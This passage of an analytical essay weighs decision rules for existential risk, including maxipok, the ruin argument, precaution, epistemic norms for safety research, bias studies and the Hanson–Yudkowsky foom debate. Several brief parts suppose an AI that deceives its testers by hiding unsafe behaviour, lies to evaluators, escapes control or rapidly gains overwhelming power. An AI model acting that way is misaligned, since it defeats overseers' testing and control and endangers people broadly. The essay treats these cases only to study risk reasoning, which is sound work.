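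A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the article, replied that a heuristic cannot be true or false, and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics. This is a fair defence of what Bostrom wrote, but it also makes the value of maxipok depend on the size of the risk. In the world government example, maxipok gives the right answer if the chance of extinction is above 5 percent and the wrong one if it is below. People who think AI has a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe can therefore use maxipok with little worry about what it leaves out, while people who put the chance at 1 in 10,000 will often need the full calculation.

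### The ruin argument

Maxipok still lets people accept some risk of catastrophe if the alternatives are worse. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter rule. If people suspect that an action could severely harm the general public or the global environment, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its proponents must prove this. The paper reserves this rule for ruin, meaning a loss from which the whole system cannot recover, and accepts ordinary risk management for other risks.

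Taleb and colleagues based the argument on repetition. Suppose an activity has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, independently of the other times. The chance of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of surviving a hundred rounds is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving ten thousand rounds is also about 37 percent. As the number of rounds grows, the chance of survival approaches zero. They added that people who think one such risk is reasonable will, for the same reasons, think the next one is reasonable too.

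An average over many players hides this problem. Suppose that in each round of a gamble, a player has a 1 percent chance of losing everything she owns and otherwise increases her wealth by 10 percent. The average result of one round is 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089 times the starting amount. If a very large number of people each play a hundred rounds, their average final wealth is about 5,000 times what they started with. But about 63 percent of them have nothing, and the rest have nearly 14,000 times their starting wealth. An insurer who owned a share in every player would do very well, but humanity is in the position of a single player, who cannot live on the winnings of the others.

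The formula assumes that the risk stays the same and that each round is independent. If people learn to halve the risk each round, starting from 1 percent, they have about a 98 percent chance of surviving forever. The rounds may also not be independent. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the laws of physics make a collider destroy the Earth on its first run, and that otherwise it can never do so. The ninety-nine later runs then add no risk, so the chance of surviving all hundred is 99 percent.

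It therefore matters what a 1 percent risk from AI means. If each new system has a separate chance of escaping control, the total risk grows as developers build more of them. But if the 1 percent expresses doubt about whether a widely used training method produces safe goals, a hundred systems trained that way may be little more dangerous than one. Taleb and colleagues were right that people should judge a policy of taking such risks, and not just the next risk, but they went too far when they said people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

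They also argued that scepticism about scientific models is a reason for more caution. Suppose a flood wall is 10 metres high and engineers expect a flood of 5 metres. If the uncertainty in their forecast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the water has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of going over the top. If the standard deviation is 2 metres, the chance is about 1 in 160. So someone who distrusts the forecast should want a higher wall. But the argument works only when the best guess is a safe outcome. If the engineers expect a 12-metre flood, doubting their forecast should make us think the wall is more likely to hold. Similarly, doubt about AI forecasts should worry a person who expects AI to be safe, but it should slightly reassure a person who is sure that AI will kill everyone.

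Taleb and colleagues treated the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is also infinite, so no finite benefit could outweigh it, and cost-benefit analysis would not apply. But this reasoning makes any two options that carry some risk of ruin equally bad, even when one risk is 1 in 2 and the other is 1 in a trillion. It also assumes that gains are always finite, but if losing the whole future is an infinite harm, then an act that saves the future should count as an infinite benefit.

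The rule also requires someone to decide which activities risk ruin. Taleb and colleagues excluded small-scale nuclear power, because its accidents are local and well studied, and included genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones. Parrott Lab, a university plant-science group, objected that this account of the crops ignores basic biology. Applying the rule to AI would lead to the same kind of argument. A system that could copy itself across the internet has the global reach that worried Taleb and colleagues, while a chess program does not, and most of the dispute would be about systems in between.

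### When caution is also dangerous

The standard objection to precaution is that it can forbid everything. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argued that strong versions of the principle are "literally paralyzing", because every step, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. A regulator who bans a pesticide may cause a poor harvest, so the principle would forbid both the pesticide and the ban. *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (Sunstein, 2005) recommended balancing costs against benefits instead.

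Taleb and colleagues avoid much of this objection because their principle covers only ruin, whereas the strong principle, as the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* describes it, is not limited to serious or irreversible damage. They can therefore support banning a pesticide that threatens all life and accept the smaller losses that follow, such as a poor harvest.

The objection applies again when doing nothing could also end in extinction. Suppose that without advanced AI, humanity has a 10 percent chance of dying out this century, mostly from engineered pandemics. Building AI has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, but otherwise cuts the 10 percent risk to 2 percent. The chance of survival is then 90 percent without AI and 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93 percent, with it. A rule against every option that could lead to ruin would forbid both. The natural solution is to choose the option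 with the lowest chance of ruin, which is very close to maxipok.

In 2002, Bostrom wrote that superintelligence should come early, because it could reduce other risks and people would have to face its dangers eventually anyway. He was also wary of strong precaution and thought that rules about who bears the burden of proof could easily become too simple.

Even so, following maxipok doesn't always mean building AI sooner. If AI's own risk in the example were 10 percent, building it would reduce the chance of survival to about 88 percent. If a ten-year delay carried a 1 percent risk of extinction but allowed researchers to cut AI's own risk from 5 to 2 percent, the chance of survival would rise to about 95 percent, better than building at once or never building. Someone who uses maxipok therefore needs the same estimates as someone who maximises expected utility.

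### A code for AI safety researchers

The proposals so far are mostly about choice, but Navaie (2026) makes a similar case about evidence in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. He argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do and how well it does on average, while safety researchers must show what it cannot be made to do, even in the worst case. A success rate of 99.9 percent is excellent for most purposes, but the remaining 0.1 percent could include a catastrophe. Researchers also can't test an AI until it fails if the failure might destroy civilisation. Navaie therefore proposes a code of eight duties.

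| Duty | What researchers should do | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, unless release would be dangerous | Outsiders can find hidden faults, including in systems that act deceptively |
| Integrity | Report failures, funding and conflicts of interest, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter | Missing results distort the picture of the risk |
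| Proportionate claims | Match each claim to its measured support | Overclaiming creates false confidence |
| Hostile replication | Have at least one independent team try to break any major safety result | One team's success does not show that a result is robust |
| Care of research materials | Keep documented, versioned copies of datasets, benchmarks and models | Others can check and build on the work |
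| Organised scepticism | Make adversarial review the default and publish the criticisms | Doubt protects against groupthink and complacency about warning signs |
| Uncertainty accounting | Keep an up-to-date register of unknowns and check how well calibrated estimates are | Sparse evidence can create an illusion of safety |
| Epistemic hygiene | Label speculation, appoint devil's advocates and invite audits from other fields | Science cannot accumulate reliably if people confuse guesses with facts |

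(His scoring guide replaces epistemic hygiene with "decision relevance", a duty to state what a result does and does not imply for the people who will act on it.)

Navaie tried a related set of measures on ten alignment papers. Nine substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. He did all the scoring himself, and the sample is too small for precise estimates. It also contains no ordinary AI papers, so it can't show whether safety research is worse in this respect. Navaie acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the code leads to better research, and he does not claim that the code can certify an AI system as safe.

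Most of the duties would be good practice in any field where mistakes do serious harm, and Navaie takes many of them from medicine, aviation and open science. He also adjusts them to the stakes. Researchers doing early conceptual work need do little more than label their conjectures, record their uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while those whose claims will justify releasing a system should normally follow all eight. Expected utility supports this approach. If a failure would do 1,000 times as much harm as releasing the system does good, release makes sense only if the chance of failure is below about 1 in 1,000. If it would do a million times as much harm, the chance has to be below about 1 in a million, which takes much more evidence to establish.

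Navaie comes closer to a special rule of evidence when he says that people should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false. This is sensible advice for a reviewer looking for mistakes, but it would be bad advice about what to believe, because high stakes do not make a claim less likely to be true.

He also warns that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception, since an advanced AI might hide its unsafe behaviour from the people testing it. Ordinary probability can deal with this. Suppose a developer starts with a credence of 60 percent that a system is safe, 30 percent that it is openly unsafe and 10 percent that it is deceptive. Safe and deceptive systems always pass the test, and openly unsafe ones pass a fifth of the time. After a pass, her credence should rise from 10 to about 13 percent that the system is deceptive, and from 60 to about 79 percent that it is safe.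 The test is still useful, but repeating it will never distinguish safe systems from deceptive ones.

### Restating the case in terms of expected utility

Expected utility can also account for the fact that nobody learns from extinction. Suppose a new machine will be worth 100 if it works, and the first version has a 10 percent chance of failing. If a failure reduces the value by 20 and engineers then fix the fault, launching the machine has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 80 = 98. A test that is certain to reveal any fault in time for a repair, but reduces the value by 5, would lower the expected utility to 95, so it isn't worth doing. But if a failure leaves nobody to repair anything, and this outcome is worth 0, launching without the test has an expected utility of only 90, so the test is worth doing. The rule for choosing is the same in both cases, but the second calculation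 includes no gains from a later attempt. Bostrom's point still matters, but only in practice, because people who are used to recoverable failures may overlook this difference and test too little.

The ruin argument is harder to absorb, because some people who maximise expected utility would keep taking the gamble that raises wealth by 10 percent or destroys it. If a player's utility is proportional to her wealth, every round improves her expected utility, so she should always play again, even though this will almost certainly ruin her in the end. A player can maximise expected utility and still stop if extra wealth adds less and less to her utility, until another 10 percent is no longer worth the risk. The argument is a serious problem for anyone who values the future in strict proportion to its size and would repeatedly stake all of it to make it larger.

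Bostrom's points about attitudes and public goods still hold almost unchanged, because they concern people and governments rather than the rule for choosing. Someone who finds extinction hard to imagine may put too low a probability into the calculation, and using the correct formula won't reveal the error. A government can calculate perfectly and still spend too little on safety if it counts only the benefits to its own citizens. Neither problem is unique to existential risk; governments also spend too little on preventing climate change, for example. But both are good reasons for international agreements and for asking outsiders to check a developer's estimates.

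A flat refusal to take any risk of ruin is untenable. Taleb and colleagues themselves treated some risks as practically zero, on the grounds that the Earth has come through about 3 billion years of natural variation. (A selection effect may weaken this argument, since we could only look back on a history we had survived.) New technologies have no such record, so someone has to decide how small their risk must be before it counts as practically zero. It would be strange to set the same limit for a slightly better video game and for a cure for cancer. But if the limit depends on what people would lose by rejecting a technology, they are again weighing risks against benefits.

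## The case that ordinary probability and decision theory are enough

Bostrom thought that people handle existential risks badly because nobody has had any practice with them. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky argued instead that people who think about extinction commit the same fallacies as people who think about anything else. Most of the chapter, which appeared in Bostrom's book in 2008, describes psychology experiments about everyday subjects such as bank tellers, egg production and drinking water. On this view, reasoning well about extinction requires no new rules, only following the usual ones, which people often fail to do even when little is at stake.

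### Ordinary mistakes and a shared field

Yudkowsky doubted that people would think more carefully if their survival depended on it, because researchers commonly find that paying people for correct answers does not remove a bias. In one study he cited, the reward came to about three months' salary. The people in these experiments make mistakes because they don't know how to do better, and telling them that humanity is at stake would not teach them how.

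Yudkowsky's one claim about extinction in particular was that disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people, or everyone, seem to trigger "a different mode of thinking". He said that people who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris calmly discuss the end of the human species, and some remark that perhaps it doesn't deserve to survive. They also stop expecting detailed predictions to require expertise. In effect, he accused people of already using a special method for extinction, and he wanted them to give it up.

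Yet he also wanted existential risk to have its own field. If physicists form a committee to assess a possible physics disaster, he thought at least one member should know the history of confident mistakes. Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" when Leo Szilard suggested that a chain reaction could be the basis of a nuclear weapon. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction in lithium-7. Lord Kelvin wrongly concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not be as much as 40 million years old. Ideally this member would also be a physicist, able to read and check the equations.

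Yudkowsky's position is therefore mixed. The skills he wanted on the committee are general enough that an engineer could use them to check a bridge. But he thought existential risks have enough problems in common to justify a group that collects such skills, much as air-crash investigators keep shared records even though aircraft obey ordinary physics. Decision theory supports this work, because doubling the stakes of a decision doubles the value of information about it. If a calculation about a dam that threatens 1,000 people deserves a month of checking, an equally doubtful calculation about a risk to 8 billion people deserves far more.

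Yudkowsky was wary of stricter rules. If merely suggesting an existential risk were enough to shut down a project, he expected scientists to stop making such suggestions, which would be worse. He admitted that he had no solution. The rule that Taleb and colleagues proposed has this practical problem, since a suspicion of severe harm is enough to trigger it.

### Three experiments and their replications

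An experiment on confidence by Alpert and Raiffa should worry anyone who estimates risks. Participants gave a low and a high figure for quantities they were unlikely to know exactly, such as total US egg production, and were supposed to be 98 percent sure that the truth lay in between. About 20 of the 1,000 true values should have fallen outside these ranges, but 426 did. Another group gave "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values, and 38 percent of the true values still fell outside. Explaining the problem to people and showing them their scores reduced the misses from 34 to 19 percent, still nearly ten times the intended 2 percent.

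Specialists did no better in some of the studies Yudkowsky cited. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

A 1982 review by Lichtenstein and colleagues found the same bias. It covered 34 experiments on how well people judge their own accuracy, and concluded that people are strongly overconfident. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later showed that one kind of overconfidence depends on which question people are asked. *So You Think You're a Bayesian?*, a forum post about his work, reports that people who rated their confidence in each answer to a quiz were overconfident by about 14 percentage points, but when they estimated at the end how many of the fifty answers they had got right, their estimates were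 about 2 points too low. They did not have to give ranges, so the finding does not overturn Alpert and Raiffa's result. But it suggests that an expert who puts a risk at one in a million could usefully ask how many of a hundred similar estimates would turn out to be badly wrong.

Yudkowsky suggested treating "a million to one" as more like 20 to 1, unless the expert has actuarial data or a precise and well-confirmed model, as with a lottery. This does not mean the disaster has a 1 in 20 chance of happening. Suppose a physicist puts a risk at one in a million, but there is a 5 percent chance that her argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1 in 20,000, which is fifty times her estimate but still small. The same correction should also lower the confidence of someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone.

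By Yudkowsky's account, another experiment, by Carson and Mitchell, varied the annual risk of death from chlorinated drinking water from 0.004 to 2.43 per 1,000 people, about a 600-fold increase. The amount people said they would pay rose only about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. If they had valued every expected death equally, they would have offered about $2,300 for the larger risk. Household budgets can explain why people offered less than that, but hardly why they offered only $15.

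Psychologists call this scope neglect. Attempts to repeat a related finding have had less consistent results. In 1997 Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000, as if a life counted for less in a larger disaster. In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues repeated two of the original studies with nearly 4,800 people in the United States and Britain. Both repetitions of one study found the same effect, but all three of the other found the opposite, a preference for saving the smaller proportion.

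Carson and Mitchell compared sizes of risk, not proportions of victims, so their result may still hold. But people may not always become less sensitive as numbers grow. It is also unclear which way a preference for saving high proportions would shift judgements about extinction, because preventing extinction saves 100 percent of the people at risk.

The conjunction fallacy, the mistake in the Linda experiment, has the longest record of criticism. In the version Yudkowsky described, 89 percent of 88 undergraduates made it. Loosemore and others objected that people misread "bank teller". Yudkowsky answered with another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, who had run the original, and this one did not use the phrase. They told 125 students that someone would roll a die with four green faces and two red ones twenty times, and offered each student $25 if their chosen colour sequence appeared.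 About 65 percent picked green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red, even though the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't appear without it.

*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, 2021) reports a close replication, with 1,032 people, of a 2001 experiment about Linda and another character, James. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. The conjunction fallacy is real but depends on the story. It appeared again for Linda, and confusion over the word "and" did not explain it, but it did not appear for James.

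Some stories about AI are probably more likely than others to make readers overestimate the probability of a detailed account, and reassuring stories can do this too. If safety depends on five safeguards all holding, and each is 90 percent likely to hold given that the ones before it do, the chance that they all hold is only 59 percent. Each safeguard added to such a list lowers that chance, but a reader may well find the longer list more comforting.

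### Do people think differently about extinction?

These experiments support Yudkowsky's claim that people make ordinary mistakes about large risks. He had no such evidence that people use a separate mode of thinking for such risks. He called this an anecdotal observation and noted that nobody had yet done experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, began to fill this gap. In their first study, of 183 Americans, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad. They then adapted a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. Most participants ranked no catastrophe as best, followed by a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and then one that kills 100 percent. The researchers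 asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the latter thinks that extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because humanity could recover from the smaller disaster.

The team asked 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. It also asked 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Different groups read different versions of the outcomes. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

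| What participants read | British sample | US sample | Oxford students | Existential risk as top cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
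| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a very long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

(In the US sample, the 10-point gap between sterility and the basic version was small enough to be chance.)

The answers to the basic version do not fit well with Yudkowsky's description, in which human deaths suddenly stop being bad when people think about extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion, so most participants answered as if they were counting deaths. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people feel strongly for the victims and therefore focus on the immediate harm. The results for the zebra version support this explanation, since more people thought about the survival of the species when the victims were animals they presumably cared less about.

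The participants may not have made a mistake. People in the first study were close to neutral on whether adding a happy person makes the world better, and someone who is neutral about that has less reason to mourn generations who are never born. However, a brief reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. Some may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted, but the increase is also what we would expect if many people had not thought about the future. Forgetting a consequence that nobody has mentioned is an ordinary mistake, and here a reminder was enough to correct it.

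Yudkowsky's observation gets some support from the minority who don't think extinction is bad. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether it would be bad if humans went extinct within a century. Between 66 and 70 percent said yes, 21 to 27 percent said it would be neither good nor bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. Most participants had pictured a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering rather than a peaceful decline. It is hard to believe that so many would call the destruction of Paris neither good nor bad. But neither team asked the same people the same question about a smaller disaster, which a real test of Yudkowsky's claim requires.

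Coleman and colleagues asked how likely people think extinction is and how much priority preventing it deserves, rather than repeating the comparison of three outcomes. The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 5 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. But the median American thought the probability would need to be 30 percent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent. In a later American sample, people ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight social issues, below law and order and above transport.

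Their answers were not very consistent. In the first American sample, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority, but 71 percent named a required probability above their own estimate. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of them contradicted themselves.

In one of two attempts to change these judgements, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would need to be for preventing it to be the top priority. This lowered the median required probability for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but it did not change how people ranked extinction against healthcare, education and other issues. Even 9.5 percent looks high, and this again looks like scope neglect. Someone who would make it the top priority to prevent a 10 percent chance of losing the city should, by the same standard, do so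 for a 1 in 80,000 chance of losing all 8 billion people.

In the other experiment, participants took a 10 to 15 minute course in expected value, and most did well on the practice questions. The training left their priorities unchanged and reduced their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent. This counts against the hope that a short course in ordinary decision theory will make the public put extinction first. But under that theory, society's priorities should depend on how much a given effort would reduce each risk, as well as on the size of the expected loss. Most participants thought that society could reduce the risk of extinction, but the researchers did not ask how much, and someone who thinks that more spending would achieve little can consistently put hospitals first.

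### When a small risk is large enough to matter

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that some people who dismiss AI risk break a rule they would accept for other technologies. The rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, calls this a basic principle of risk management that applies everywhere "from aviation to zoo-keeping".

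Under expected utility, a precaution that costs *c* and removes a probability *p* of a loss *L* is worth taking if *pL* is greater than *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If the loss is a thousand times larger and the cost is the same, the precaution is worth taking against a probability a thousand times smaller. So people can demand far more care over extinction than over a factory fire without adopting any special rule.

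Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the rubber-like seals in its booster rockets had warned that the weather was too cold for a safe launch. NASA officials objected to the warning, and the company's managers overruled their engineers. Price thinks the standard for AI should be much stricter than the one for a shuttle. He suggests the accident rate in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species.

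Price was criticizing a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, in which the editors told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already causes harm today. He argued that people who dismiss a catastrophic risk need much stronger evidence than people who take it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm, and that the editors could not have had such evidence. He accepted that leading researchers disagree about the danger, and did not claim it was certain.

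This is a good argument for studying the risk, but it does less to show which risks people should accept. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths. That easily justifies paying researchers to study the danger but does not by itself justify giving up a medical technology that would save a million lives. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms treat many healthy people as possible heart attack victims to avoid missing a real one, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each is trying to avoid the worse of two errors. For AI, investigating a danger that turns out not to exist costs little, but abandoning the technology because of one might mean losing a great deal. If the cost of the precaution grows as fast as the possible loss, the ratio *c*/*L* stays the same, and so does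 the probability required to justify the precaution.

*Nature*'s editors could also answer that public attention is limited and that present harms deserve more of it. Price replies that regulators will have to deal with both, and that early decisions about AI will limit later ones. He may be right, but his rule cannot determine how much attention each problem should get.

Price recognises that a rule like his might seem to let anyone block a project by describing a large enough disaster, a problem known as Pascal's mugging. He replies that practical decisions have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This reply works for AI only if there is some reason to trust those probabilities.

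### The rules do not supply the probabilities

The obvious objection to relying on general principles is that someone can know all the rules of probability and have no idea how likely an AI catastrophe is. The rules govern how a person's credences should fit together and how evidence should change them, but they don't determine what credence to start with. Suppose a laboratory catches an AI system lying to its testers, and two observers agree that this is three times as likely if advanced AI will end in catastrophe as it is otherwise. If one observer started with a credence of 1 percent in catastrophe and the other with 50 percent, the rules allow both starting points and require the first observer to move to about 3 percent and the second to 75 percent.

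Real estimates differ by similar amounts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event, and the median respondent put the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 40 and 60 percent. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question in 2023, their median was 5 percent. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced considerably between the two surveys, so the gap doesn't show that either group reasoned badly.

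Experts also disagree among themselves. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may give people reasons to worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it.

What people should do can depend on the size of the estimate. In the earlier example, in which AI would protect humanity from other dangers, someone who puts AI's own risk at 5 percent should build it and someone who puts it at 10 percent should not, even though both use the same decision theory.

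Price fairly replies that risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities. NASA's managers aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the NASA engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the *Challenger* disaster put it at about 1 in 100. Since people at NASA could disagree a thousandfold about a machine their own colleagues had built, disagreement about AI doesn't show that the usual rules of probability and decision theory have stopped working. Price sees no alternative to using the rough estimates available when a decision can't wait, because doing nothing is also a choice.

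The objection shows that general principles alone cannot support either alarm or calm about AI. But it doesn't favor special methods, which don't supply the missing probabilities either. Even the rule against any risk of ruin requires somebody to judge which risks are practically zero.

### Explaining away the other side's estimate

People who disagree about a probability may be tempted to attribute the other side's estimate to bias, and Yudkowsky described many biases they could cite. They might say that someone fears AI because they have seen too many *Terminator* films, or that someone doesn't fear it because they have never imagined human extinction, which has no precedent to remember. A critic who knows enough biases can find one to explain any estimate, high or low.

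Yudkowsky knew this and warned against it repeatedly. He cited experiments by Taber and Lodge, who gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students who knew most about politics were the most prone to bias, apparently because they could think of more objections to arguments they disliked. He feared that readers would use his chapter in the same way and become slower to change their minds.

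His advice was to show first that an opponent has made factual errors that matter. If there are none, the opponent's psychology is irrelevant. Anyone who wants to know the yearly chance of an asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record, even if a critic might call a novel about such a strike apocalyptic. This counts against critics such as Carrico, who treated the style of futurist writing as a reason to doubt its content. Similarly, Yudkowsky's own list of reasons why so few people work on existential risk, which includes overconfidence and the influence of films, could explain why people neglect a real danger but is not evidence that the danger is real.

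The warning is slightly too strong. When a forecast depends mainly on someone's judgement, evidence that such judgements are usually overconfident is directly relevant. It should reduce the weight we give to confident reassurance as well as to confident predictions of doom. Yudkowsky applied this to his own forecast. He had once put a 90 percent probability on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By the time he wrote the chapter, he thought this was "complete gibberish" and could no longer see where he had got the numbers.

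## The case for judging AI by the record of earlier technologies

Hanson accepted most of what Yudkowsky said about bias but was much less worried about AI. On 10 June 2006 he replied to Yudkowsky's two draft chapters and called the one on biases excellent. He objected to the other chapter, particularly to the idea that a single, fairly isolated AI could suddenly go from negligible to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought that what economists and biologists knew about growth made this unlikely. If he was right, the record of earlier technologies can supply some of the probabilities that general principles do not.

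### Why an isolated AI would fall behind

Yudkowsky wrote that humans have never rewritten their own brains and that evolution has never redesigned mutation and selection, whereas an AI could rewrite its code from scratch. Hanson answered that code is only one part of the system that would improve an AI, just as genes are one part of natural selection and culture is one part of human progress. He said that every such system has some parts that are easy to change and others that are hard, and asked why the balance should be so different for AI. He also complained that Yudkowsky was relying on intuition after warning readers not to trust their intuitions about what an AI would want.

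Hanson's argument starts from the claim that where knowledge builds up in many small pieces that fit together, most improvement happens in the largest system that can share the pieces. Animals share genes within a species, so one family's useful mutations matter little compared with those it receives from the rest of the species. People share ideas through language, copying and trade. Although a person can combine ideas in her own head far more easily than she can explain them to anyone else, most of the innovations she uses came from other people. So a modest advantage in internal sharing would not let an AI improve faster than the rest of the world. It would need a far better way of producing knowledge, and sharing that knowledge internally would also have to be vastly easier than sharing it with outsiders.

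Suppose the world has a million researchers, and an AI in a basement does the work of a thousand. If the two sides exchange nothing, the AI has to become a thousand times as productive to keep up. If it instead reads everyone else's papers and publishes none of its own, it would have the results of 1,001,000 researchers against the world's 1,000,000, a lead of 0.1 percent. To learn twice as much each year as everyone else, it would have to produce as much research as the rest of the world combined.

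This is a good argument against a project in a basement, but it relies on the project being small. A company that ran a million copies of one AI might meet both of Hanson's conditions, because the copies could share what they learned by exchanging files, and outsiders would see none of it. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), a post about a later live debate between the two men, raised a similar problem with governments. A state can start with a large share of the world's research and keep secrets well, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. According to the commenter, Hanson's separate answer was that governments would be too slow to see what the technology was about to do. The United States has since restricted exports of AI chips, which suggests that at least one government has begun to anticipate what AI could do.

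Hanson's favourite historical case was Douglas Engelbart, whom he discussed when he and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in late 2008 on the blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts; "foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Engelbart understood in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and use those to build better ones still. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asked what odds anyone should have given this team of taking over the world. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

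Yudkowsky found the comparison between Engelbart's mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools helped people type, draw and communicate, but the people who designed the next version had the same brains as before. Yudkowsky thought the important question was how directly a system's output improves whatever produces that output. Hanson did not see why an AI would have more of this cumulative advantage than a team of people with good tools. Engelbart's case cannot settle the disagreement, because his brain was the one component his team could not upgrade. But it shows that a plan for self-improvement can be right about the technology and still give its inventors very little power.

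### Four jumps in growth

Hanson also drew on a longer record, describing history as a series of steady growth rates separated by rare, sudden jumps to a faster one. He counted perhaps four jumps: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimated from their timing and size that another jump was perhaps already overdue, that it would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every week to month.

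That is a forecast of major change. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) had already described a world economy with a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits the return on investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits how much people invest. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson named machine intelligence as a technology that could cause the next jump. He agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly.

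Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about who would gain from the jump. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent. He thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of the chance of human extinction, which could come about in other ways. Hanson noted that the first form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, while the first farmers and the first industrialists did nothing similar. He attributed this difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time, partly because people came to share more standards. He listed fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. For example, a few crucial design choices increase the gap, and a need to buy parts from one another reduces it. Yudkowsky accepted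 the whole list and added some of his own, including how quickly a competitor can turn its output into new resources.

Whether two things are alike depends on what we want to know, and a good abstraction keeps the features relevant to the question. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but we can ignore its colour unless we are judging it as a wall decoration. Hanson preferred his approach because its concepts came from the study of economic growth, where thousands of researchers had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky had worked out most of his concepts himself, and few other analysts had adopted them.

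### The weak inside view

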